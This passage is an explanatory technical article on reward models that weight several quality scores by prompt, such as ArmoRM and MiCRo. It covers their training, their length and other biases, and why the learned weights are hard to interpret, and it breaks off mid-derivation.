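# Interpreting Learned Prompt-Dependent Weights in Multi-Objective Reward Models

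## Reward models that weigh several scores according to the prompt

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train and select language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some reward models first score the response on several qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, and then combine the scores in a weighted sum. In one family of these models, a second, much smaller network uses the prompt to set the weights, so safety can have a large weight for one prompt and almost none for another. Anyone who runs such a model can print the weights, but interpreting them is harder.

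In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fitting a chatbot to people's preferences, developers fit a reward model to human judgments, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A simpler variant generates many responses to each prompt and trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring one. With either method, the chatbot will probably learn any quirks the reward model has.

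### Learning from comparisons

The human judgments usually come as preference pairs: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves, as Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the subject, points out. To turn picks into scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$, it gives the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

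$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

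The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. A reward of 4 on one prompt therefore does not indicate a better response than a reward of 2 on another.

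### What a single number hides

A preference pair records which response won but not why. Lambert lists what a reward model must compress into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison. The pair also doesn't record how strong the preference was. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

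Length is the standard example of a hidden bias in reward scores. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model can do quite well in training by simply favouring length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant length biases in every reward model it tested, but not all in the same direction. An older model favoured long answers. Some newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, instead favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. Neither bias was visible from a score alone, so the researchers had to build matched long and short versions of correct answers and see how the rankings changed.

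### Several scores and a weighted sum

A multi-objective reward model scores some qualities of a response separately. Each score comes from its own component, called a reward head. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict all five ratings.

Five numbers do not rank two responses, though. If one response is more correct and the other more coherent, someone has to decide how much each counts. The usual device is a weighted sum, with a weight $w_k$ for each head's score $r_k$:

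$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(x,y)$$

Wang, Dong and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because that mixture best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. RewardBench is a common test for reward models. They gave complexity and verbosity zero weight.

The choice of weights can determine which response scores higher. In a hypothetical case with two heads, a user asks about the risks of combining two medicines. Response A is detailed but a little reckless, while response B is cautious but a little short on detail.

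| | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, A wins by 0.13. If the two weights are swapped, B wins by 0.23, even though the responses and their scores on each head are the same. The winner changes at a helpfulness weight of 5/9, or about 0.56. If A had scored higher on both heads, it would have won with any positive weights.

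### Labelled and latent heads

The heads in HelpSteer2 are labelled, meaning that each learned from ratings of a named quality. Such ratings are expensive to collect. Wang, Dong and colleagues engaged about 1,000 annotators, collected an average of more than three sets of ratings per response, and discarded roughly half of the annotations, leaving 21,362 rated responses.

A latent head learns from plain preference pairs alongside several other heads, without named ratings or an assigned specialism. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach because it costs less and because a list of qualities drawn up in advance will miss much of what people care about. They prove that when preferences come from a mixture of groups with different tastes, a single Bradley–Terry model keeps some error however large the network is. Several heads, mixed according to the prompt, can represent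 the groups separately.

The drawback of latent heads is that researchers have to name them after training. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained a model with five latent heads on preference data from different subject areas, and named each head after the subject that dominated the 50 prompts on which it had the most weight. When a user asked whether to crush garlic ten minutes before cooking it, the model put 0.877 of the weight on the "cooking" head and 0.123 on the "academic" head. This split looks sensible, since the user also wanted to know about the chemistry.

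### Why let the prompt set the weights?

Developers were adjusting the balance between scores by prompt before anyone trained a network to do it. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta's researchers built partly because they suspected that the tension between the two aims would confuse a single model. A hand-written rule then chose between the two scores, in effect giving one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw out unsafe answers or if the response's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

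Wang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the rule with a weighting network, a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs one weight per head. Their model, ArmoRM, has 19 labelled heads. It is the only reward model tested in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) that outputs a set of named scores.

Their argument against fixed weights rests on a contrast. Some prompts easily provoke unsafe responses, and there the safety score should get a large weight, so that unsafe responses rank below safe ones. With a maths question safety hardly matters, and the scores related to helpfulness should dominate. Any fixed set of weights has to compromise between the two. (They did get higher benchmark accuracy with the weighting network than with fixed weights.)

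Two answers to a maths question will usually be about equally safe. If the safety head gives them the same score, even a huge safety weight does no harm, because it adds the same amount to both totals. A large safety weight can do harm when the head is noisy. Suppose noise makes the head rate the worse answer 0.05 safer, while the better answer leads by 0.1 on helpfulness. With weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, the worse answer gains a 0.035 advantage from the noise, which outweighs the better answer's 0.03 advantage on helpfulness. One reason to vary the weights by prompt is therefore that heads are imperfect. The other, which Shen and colleagues stress, is that people may want different trade-offs in different conversations. Two users can both want a helpful and harmless assistant and still disagree about what that means for the task in front of them.

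### The original case for visible weights

Besides accuracy, Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted a reward model that people could inspect and repair. In their example, a model shows that a response earned its high score 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length, which suggests that the model may be biased towards long answers. If users could also change the weights, they could set helpfulness to 100% and remove the bias before a chatbot learned to give needlessly long answers. In a blog post about their model, they call such a model "debuggable". More broadly, they hoped people could check whether a reward model's scores depend on the same considerations as a person's judgment.

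This is a reasonable goal, and something close to it has worked in a simpler setting. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had language models score responses on 89 written criteria and fitted one weight to each. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers changed the reward to penalise it, and models trained on the new reward were substantially less swayed by users' stated opinions. But their weights are the same for every prompt, and every criterion has a written definition. Weights are harder to interpret when a network varies them by prompt, or when they apply to latent heads, which have no written definitions.

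The 40% and 60% are shares of a score rather than weights. In the medicine example, the helpfulness head has a weight of 0.7 but contributes 0.63 of response A's total score of 0.75, which is 84%.

### Four questions inside the word "interpretable"

When someone calls a model of this kind interpretable, they may be answering any of four questions:

1. Which weights did the prompt receive?
2. Why did it receive them?
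3. What does each head measure?
4. What did the weights do to the verdict?

The weights a prompt received are easy to find because the model outputs them, though some models adjust them afterwards. ArmoRM, for example, applies a length correction between the weighting network and the total, so the number that multiplies a head's score can differ from the one the network produced.

A neural network produces these weights, and seeing them does not reveal what in the input led to them. For example, the code that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with ArmoRM runs the model on a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest final coefficient, 0.199, belongs to a head trained on ratings of the complexity of computer code. There may be a good explanation for this, but the printed output does not include it.

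A label records what annotators were asked to rate, but the head may have learned something else that correlates with it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so they added the correction. Without it, the "40% for helpfulness" in their example could have been partly a reward for length. Labels can also overlap. In the HelpSteer2 data, ratings of helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other would often leave the ranking unchanged. Latent heads are even harder to interpret. The name "cooking" describes the prompts on which a head gets weight, not whether the head gives higher scores to cooking answers that are accurate, friendly or long. The group that chose the name raised this objection two months later. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) write that weights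 show which prompts a head receives, but not how it scores the responses.

A weight's effect on the verdict also depends on the scores. Multiplying a head's weight by the difference between its scores for the two responses gives what Wang, Mu and colleagues call the head's contribution contrast, which measures how much the head shifts the verdict towards one response. In the medicine example, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the helpfulness head contributes 0.28 towards A and the safety head contributes 0.15 towards B, so A wins by 0.13. If both responses had been equally helpful, the helpfulness head would have contributed nothing, and B would have won on safety even though helpfulness had 70% of the weight.

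## How the weighting networks are built and trained

Designers of weighting networks usually start from ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues built in two stages. They fitted 19 labelled heads to ratings of responses, then froze the heads and trained a weighting network on preference pairs. Developers of latent heads don't use ratings and train the heads and the weighting network together, which gives the weights a different meaning.

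### Nineteen heads on one frozen model

Most of ArmoRM is a copy of Llama-3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. This list, called the hidden state, carries information about all the text up to that token. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the response as a summary of the prompt and response.

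Their copy came from an ordinary reward model, which an overlapping team had already trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to give one overall score. They froze this part, called the backbone, so later training could not change it. Each head then multiplies the hidden state $f(x,y)$ by its own list of coefficients $v_k$ and adds up the results:

$$r_k(x,y) = v_k^\top f(x,y)$$

The coefficients minimise the squared difference between the head's score and the rating in the data. With the backbone frozen, this is plain linear regression, and the researchers ran it on a CPU. The ratings came from eight public datasets.

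| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
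| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a language-model judge |

The eighth dataset, with 2,400 maths examples, adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction-following head. The researchers rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1, and turned BeaverTails' safe and unsafe labels into 1 and 0. No example has all 19 ratings, so they calculated the error only on the ratings each example had.

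Helpfulness appears twice in the table. HelpSteer's ratings came from 200 human annotators in the United States and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, with different instructions, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues gave each dataset's helpfulness ratings a separate head. As a result, ArmoRM has no single "weight on helpfulness". It has only one safety head, which was trained on yes-or-no labels.

All 19 heads also take the same 4,096 numbers as input, which earlier training had shaped to predict overall preference. If those numbers contain no information about some quality, a linear head can't recover it, whatever the head is called.

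### From the prompt to the weights

The weighting network takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input. Llama processes text from left to right, so this hidden state cannot depend on the response that follows, and every response to a given prompt gets the same weights. Obtaining the hidden state requires no extra computation, because the backbone already produces it when processing the prompt and response.

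The network itself has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Altogether the network has about 6.3 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the backbone's. Its last layer produces 19 numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{19}$, which a softmax function turns into weights:

$$w_k(x) = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

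With only three heads and outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so one head can gain weight only if others lose it.

### The verbosity penalty

Positive weights cause a problem when nearly all the heads give higher scores to longer answers. Any mixture of such heads will favour length too, and the network has no way to give length a negative weight. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract some of the verbosity head's score from each of the others before the weights apply:

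$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with the verbosity score across the responses in UltraFeedback. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than raw values. This gives no formula for $\lambda_k$, so finding it requires a search. With ordinary correlation, $\lambda_k$ would be the slope from regressing the head's score on the verbosity score. For example, it would be 0.6 for a head whose score rises by 0.6 on average when verbosity rises by 1.

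The penalties stay the same for every prompt. They remove the link with verbosity on average over UltraFeedback, but a link could easily remain within one kind of prompt, such as maths questions. The total reward is then

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

In the example code on the model's download page, Wang, Xiong and colleagues apply the same correction to the weights instead of the scores. This gives the same total, but the effective coefficients (the numbers that multiply the raw scores) can be negative.

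### Training without target weights

For the last stage the researchers collected about a million preference pairs from ten datasets. They trained only the weighting network and one extra number, $\beta$, with the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The formula multiplies the score gap by $\beta$ because the heads work on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, so two decent responses might differ by only 0.02. Without $\beta$, that gap would give the higher-scoring response a 50.5% chance of winning. With $\beta$ at its starting value of 100, the gap becomes 2 and the chance rises to 88%. A positive $\beta$ never changes which response is favored. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each on a single graphics card.

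None of the ten datasets contains a correct weight for any prompt. The only label is which response won, and the network has to find weights that make the winners score higher. The mathematics of the update is simple enough to follow. For one pair, let $d_k$ be head $k$'s adjusted score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let $\bar d$ be the weighted average of these gaps. Training pushes the network's output $a_k$ up or down in proportion to

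$$w_k\,(d_k - \bar d)$$

A head therefore gains weight if its score gap in favour of the preferred response is larger than the weighted average gap across heads. Suppose three heads have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gaps of +0.10, +0.02 and −0.05. The weighted average is 0.046, so the first head gains weight and the other two lose it, even though the second also scored the preferred response higher.

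Wang, Xiong and colleagues wanted safety to count for more on risky prompts, but nothing in the loss refers to safety or risk, which limits how much one can infer from a weight. The safety head will get a large weight on such prompts only if the gaps between its scores for the two responses were unusually good at predicting the preferred one on similar prompts in training. If another head's gaps predicted it better, perhaps because its scores reflected refusals, that head would get the large weight instead.

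The choice of pairs also affects what the network learns. Five of the ten datasets also supplied ratings for the heads. About a third of the pairs come from UltraFeedback, where the response with the higher overall or average rating from GPT-4 counts as the preferred one. On prompts that resemble UltraFeedback, the network can do well by learning the rule that turned ratings into preferences. That rule is sensible to learn from the data, but it would reveal little about what people care about.

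### Latent heads as groups of judges

MiCRo, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, has no ratings to fit heads to. It starts from the assumption that the people who judged the pairs belong to $K$ groups with different tastes. Nobody knows which group made which judgment, or what the groups are. Each head stands for one group's taste, and the weighting network estimates how likely it is, given the prompt, that the judgment came from each group:

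$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\; \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

MiCRo is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, so a weight of 0.7 on group $k$ means that 70% of the judgments on this prompt should come from that group. In ArmoRM, the same weight on a quality means that its score counts for 70% of the total. This difference is easy to miss because both models produce their weights with a softmax, which makes them add up to 1.

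Shen and colleagues used a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model as the backbone and added linear heads and a weighting network with a single 128-unit layer. They trained the heads and the network together by minimising the negative log of the probability above for the preferred response.

The heads differed in which criteria they judged well. One training set, RPR, pairs each comparison with a criterion such as clarity or humour, but the researchers left the criteria out in this first stage of training. Of the ten heads trained on RPR, one picked the right response on all 53 clarity pairs in the test set but on only a third of the creativity pairs. Another was right on 90% of the creativity pairs and 28% of the clarity pairs. A single-score model trained on the same data got 68% on creativity and 47% on clarity.

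### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

ArmoRM averages the heads' scores and then converts the result into a probability, whereas MiCRo converts each head's score difference into a probability and then averages. For example, if one of two equally weighted heads puts the first response ahead by 4 and the other puts it behind by 2, then with a standard logistic function, ArmoRM's method gives a probability of about 0.73 that the first response is preferred, and MiCRo's gives about 0.55.

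| | Averaging scores | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | σ(0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2) = σ(1) | 0.5 × σ(4) + 0.5 × σ(−2) = 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.12 |
| Chance that the first response wins | 0.73 | 0.55 |

When a model averages scores, one head with a large score difference can outweigh the others. Averaging probabilities limits this effect, because once a head gives the first response a probability near 1, a larger score difference adds almost nothing. The two methods can therefore favour different responses. If a head with weight 0.4 has a score difference of +4 and a head with weight 0.6 has a difference of −2, averaging scores gives the first response a 60% chance of being preferred, while averaging probabilities gives it 46%.

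The choice also affects what the heads learn. When the loss averages scores, every head gets the same message from a pair, scaled by its weight: move towards the winner. When the loss averages probabilities, the size of the push on head $k$ is

$$q_k\,(1 - p_k), \qquad q_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gave to the actual winner. The number $q_k$ is the head's responsibility for the pair, meaning the probability that the judgment came from its group now that the winner is known. A head that strongly disagreed with the result has a tiny responsibility, so training mostly leaves it alone. If two equally weighted heads have gaps of +4 and −5, the dissenting head gets a push of 0.007. Under score averaging it would get 0.31, and would soon stop dissenting.

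Wang, Mu and colleagues say they train their latent heads on averaged probabilities because this encourages the heads to behave differently. To score a response, however, their model uses the weighted average of the heads' scores, as does the 20-head model in their later study. This is practical because training a chatbot requires a number for each response, and averaged probabilities only compare two responses. But it means that the quantity fitted in training is slightly different from the one that decides which response wins. For example, a gap of 12 between two responses' scores on one head gives almost the same training loss as a gap of 6, because both imply near-certainty, but it has twice the effect on the difference between their final scores.

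### What the theorem proves

Shen and colleagues support the mixture with a theorem about the error that a single Bradley–Terry model can't remove. Suppose each group makes at least a share $\rho$ of the judgments on every prompt. Then for any reward function $r$,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\geq\; 2\rho K\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar p_k)\big] + H$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is group $k$'s average probability of preferring the first of two responses to the prompt, and the variance measures how much the groups differ. The last term, $H$, is the uncertainty in the groups' choices that remains even if we know which group is judging.

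For example, two equally common groups might judge the same pair of responses, with one group preferring response A 90% of the time and the other 10%. The best single prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. Predicting 90% or 10% according to the judge's group lowers the average loss to 0.33. The difference is 0.37, above the formula's lower bound of 0.32.

However, the proof doesn't require the single model to be a Bradley–Terry model. It only requires a prediction that doesn't depend on which group is judging, and a mixture whose weights depend only on the prompt also meets that condition. MiCRo's best prediction for this pair would also be 50%, with the same loss of 0.69. The theorem therefore supports giving the model information about the judge rather than giving it several heads.

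The paper assumes that both responses are independent draws from the same chatbot. By symmetry, every group then prefers the first response half the time on average, so the variance in the formula is zero and the bound gives no information about disagreement between groups. The argument does work if one applies it to each pair of responses separately before averaging, as in the example.

Using several heads does have an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover. If a single Bradley–Terry model gives A a 73% chance against B, and B a 73% chance against C, it must give A an 88% chance against C. A mixture doesn't have this constraint, and preferences in real populations may well violate it.

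### Pulling the weights towards even

Left alone, a mixture can collapse, with one head taking nearly all the weight. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues add a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that favours some solutions over others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_k w_k(x) \log w_k(x)$$

MiCRo's training loss includes a term that is lowest when all the weights are equal. Its coefficient of 0.5 is large enough to push the weights strongly toward equality. With ten heads, moving from all the weight on one head to equal weights lowers the loss by 1.15, while a model that guesses at random has a loss of only 0.69 per pair. Unsurprisingly, later measurements found MiCRo's weights to be almost uniform.

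Wang, Mu and colleagues kept this architecture but used a loss that penalises even weights on any one prompt instead of encouraging them. The loss also rewards even use of the heads across a batch of prompts and penalises heads whose score differences rise and fall together. A term added by the developer can therefore make the same network's weights concentrated or nearly equal, which is a good reason to check the loss before interpreting how concentrated they are.

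### Adapting the weights to what a user wants

MiCRo's second stage supplies the missing information about the judge by adding a line of context to the prompt, such as a request for clear and easy-to-follow instructions. The researchers retrain the weighting network on 50 labelled pairs per criterion and leave the heads unchanged.

Here the weighting network does get targets, though no person writes them. They come from Hedge, an algorithm for combining the forecasts of several advisers, which moves weight towards the advisers who have been right. If head $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gave probability $p_k$ to the response that won, its target weight is

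$$w_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_k\; p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\; p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The researchers compute these targets for each pair and train the network to reproduce them from the prompt and context, so that it can set weights for pairs it hasn't seen. The parameter $\tau$ controls how far the weights shift toward heads that gave the winner a higher probability. Suppose two heads start with weights of 0.5 each and give the winner probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. With $\tau = 1$, the new weights are 0.67 and 0.33, the same as the responsibilities $q_k$ above. With $\tau = 0.5$, they are 0.8 and 0.2.

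Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR. At those values Hedge is nearly winner-takes-all. If two heads gave the preferred response probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, the target weight for the better head would still be over 0.99999. The network's weights are less extreme because it fits many pairs with different best heads. A weight of 0.6 after this stage is therefore closer to an estimate that the head would be best on about 60% of such pairs than to a measure of how much the user values something.

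With context, MiCRo reached 82% average accuracy on RPR, against 66% for a single-score model and 78% for a mixture with fixed weights. On HelpSteer2 it reached 78%, two points ahead of both. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the paper's table shows that only MiCRo had the context as part of its supervision. When the researchers trained on a much larger general dataset and tested on RPR, the single-score model rose to 80%, one point behind MiCRo's 81%. One point is about seven of the 699 pairs in the RPR test set.

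### Weighting distributions, task models and policies

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used a prompt-dependent network to weight ranges of estimates instead of single scores. Each of ArmoRM's scores is replaced with a low estimate that the true rating should exceed most of the time, a high estimate that it should seldom exceed, and others in between. The weighting network averages the heads' low estimates, then their high estimates, and so on. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the mean of the resulting estimates, so the weights play the same role in ranking responses as they do in ArmoRM. The range adds information about risk, which Dorka used to train a chatbot that produced fewer extremely bad answers.

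*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) selects a whole reward model for each prompt. A small network sorts the prompt into one of five tasks, such as roleplay or text creation, and sends it to that task's model. This network was trained on labels, because people can say which task a prompt belongs to, so an auditor can check its decisions against the correct task. Within each task's model, several experts evaluate separate capabilities, such as empathy in roleplay. Another network combines their internal representations nonlinearly, and at that level there are no weights to read.

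In *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) weight policies, the language models that write the responses. They build on direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They model the judgments with the same mixture of Bradley–Terry models as MiCRo. They report that minimising its loss directly makes training unstable and obscures what the experts specialise in, so they alternate between computing each expert's responsibility for each pair and training the weighting network to predict those responsibilities from the prompt. This amounts to using Hedge's targets with $\tau = 1$.

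### ArmoRM's accuracy, in 2024 and since

In mid-2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for an NVIDIA model with 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM ranked first at its release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*.

ArmoRM no longer holds that rank. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists it as 24th on the leaderboard in September 2025. A larger model from Dorka, with 27 billion parameters, was third, so weighting networks were still competitive.

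ArmoRM at first kept up with models of its size on newer tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it averages within half a point of an 8-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork over five sets of maths, coding and similar tasks. By 2025 it had fallen far behind. A comparison by Skywork gives ArmoRM 69.3 on RM-Bench, while *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reports 96% for Skywork's newer model of the same size.

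Skywork also lists ArmoRM at 66.5 on RewardBench 2, down from 90.4 on the original. Part of the drop comes from the format. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models in general score about 20 points lower on the new test. Most of it requires a model to pick the best of four responses rather than the better of two, on prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used.

Even a current benchmark score only partly predicts how useful a reward model will be. In experiments with 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers that a model picked out of 16 candidates. The score was less predictive for reinforcement learning, where reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good chatbots. Some of the highest-scoring ones did worse because they came from a different base model than the chatbot they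 were used to train.

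## Why a weight is hard to trace and easy to misread

ArmoRM's documentation comes with one worked example, the request for synonyms of "beautiful". The response is a bare list of nine words, including "Gorgeous", "Pretty" and (twice) "Stunning". The code from Wang, Xiong and colleagues then prints the three effective coefficients that are furthest from zero:

| Head | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|
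| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction following | 0.079 |

These numbers don't establish that ArmoRM mistook the request for a programming task, or that it penalises long answers more than usual on this prompt, though either could be true.

With 19 heads, equal weights would be 0.053 each, so code complexity, at 0.199, has nearly four times an equal share but only a fifth of the total. If the released model follows the formula in the paper, the length correction changes only the coefficient on verbosity, so 0.199 and 0.079 are also the weights the network produced. The other 17 heads share the remaining 72%, and none of them, except possibly verbosity, has a weight above 0.079.

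The label "code complexity" is doubtful here too, because this head was trained only on responses to programming requests. It is unclear what it measures in a list of adjectives. If it gives higher scores to short, plain answers, a large weight might be sensible. The five HelpSteer heads can be partly checked, because the prompt comes from HelpSteer's validation data. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the actual ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, and the heads predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The predictions are all a bit low but follow the order of the actual ratings. The list has no code complexity rating to compare with.

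### Tracing a weight back to the prompt

The weighting network's input is a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the whole prompt. No single number stands for a word or a topic. The words "synonyms" and "beautiful" and the shortness of the request all affect the same numbers, and 32 layers of computation mix those effects together.

The list then passes through the network's 3,072 ReLU units. For any one prompt, some units output zero and the others pass on their input. As long as that pattern holds, the outputs before the softmax are a linear function of the 4,096 numbers. A different prompt can produce a different pattern, and so a different linear function. The word "synonyms" could therefore raise the weight on code complexity in this question and lower it in a request for a poem.

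The softmax is another complication, because one head's weight can rise when another head's output falls. If three heads' outputs go from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0, the second head's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.42, although its own output hasn't changed. Only the ratio of two weights depends on those two heads alone:

$$\log \frac{w_j}{w_k} = a_j - a_k$$

So it is easier to ask why code complexity got 2.5 times as much weight as instruction following than to ask why code complexity got a weight of 0.199. The 2.5 ratio corresponds to a gap of 0.93 between their outputs.

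Of the standard tools for questions like this, a gradient takes the least computation. It measures how fast an output changes as the numbers representing each word change slightly, so it would show which words the gap of 0.93 is most sensitive to. But a user can't change a word slightly, and the gradient may be quite different once the word has changed. It is also better to take gradients of the outputs than of the weights, because the softmax flattens near its extremes. The same small change in a head's output moves a weight of 0.2 about sixteen times as far as a weight of 0.99.

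Matched prompt edits test how the weight responds to real changes in the prompt. A researcher could replace "beautiful" with "fast", ask for antonyms instead of synonyms, or ask for a paragraph about beauty instead of a list. If the weight on code complexity stayed near 0.2 for every request for a list of words and fell for the paragraph, the list format would be a likely cause. The researcher would also need some rewordings that keep the meaning the same, to see how much the weight changes with wording alone. This method is limited because most edits change several things at once. For example, asking for a paragraph changes the topic a little as well as the format.

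A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the prompt, such as whether it concerns programming, from the 4,096 numbers. If it succeeds, the information is available to the weighting network, but the network may not use it. To find out, a researcher would have to remove that information from the numbers and see whether the weights change.

A surrogate model summarizes how the weights vary across many prompts. The researcher labels thousands of prompts with readable features, such as topic, length and whether the user wants a list, and fits a small decision tree or linear formula that predicts the weights from them. A good fit would give a rule of thumb for when code complexity gets a large weight. But the rule might leave out the real cause if nobody included it as a feature, and a surrogate that explains 60% of the variation in a weight can be badly wrong about any one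 prompt.

No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to a weighting network. The closest is *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which adapts interpretability tools for language models to reward models and tries them on ArmoRM and a single-score model from Skywork. Its analysis of ArmoRM covers the scores rather than the weights. Nadaf left out the weighting network because the right combination of the 19 heads differs from prompt to prompt, and used the plain average of their coefficient lists instead.

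Nadaf's results suggest that a similar analysis of the weights could give different answers depending on how importance is measured. Nadaf measured the importance of each model's 64 components in two ways. The first was how much each component adds directly to the final score. The second was activation patching, which replaces a component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reruns the model and records how much the score changes. In ArmoRM, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of −0.28, 0.13 and 0.08 on three preference pairs. In one Skywork example, the component with the largest direct contribution had almost no effect when patched, while the largest patching effect came from a component in the first layer.

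This evidence is thin, with only one pair for each of three qualities, and some mismatch is expected because an early component affects everything after it. Still, the mismatch is a good reason to check any map of what "contributed" to a weight against real edits.

### What the training data leave open

Even a complete trace of how the trained network turns a prompt into weights wouldn't show whether the preference data required those weights, and the data often didn't.

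As before, $d_k$ is head $k$'s score gap in favour of the preferred response. The model's overall gap is $\sum_k w_k d_k$, and the training loss depends on the weights only through this sum. Even if we knew exactly what the sum should be, we would have only one equation for the weights. Nineteen weights that add up to 1 can vary in 18 independent ways, and one equation would normally leave 17 of them undetermined.

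Three heads are enough to show how much room this leaves. If their gaps are 0.10, 0.04 and −0.02, all of these weights give the same lead:

| Weights | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.050 + 0.012 − 0.004 | 0.058 |
| 0.65, 0.00, 0.35 | 0.065 + 0.000 − 0.007 | 0.058 |
| 0.30, 0.70, 0.00 | 0.030 + 0.028 − 0.000 | 0.058 |

The middle head could have any weight from 0 to 0.7 without affecting the loss on this pair. More generally, adding a change $v_k$ to each weight makes no difference if the weights stay positive and

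$$\sum_k v_k = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k v_k d_k = 0 \text{ for every pair}$$

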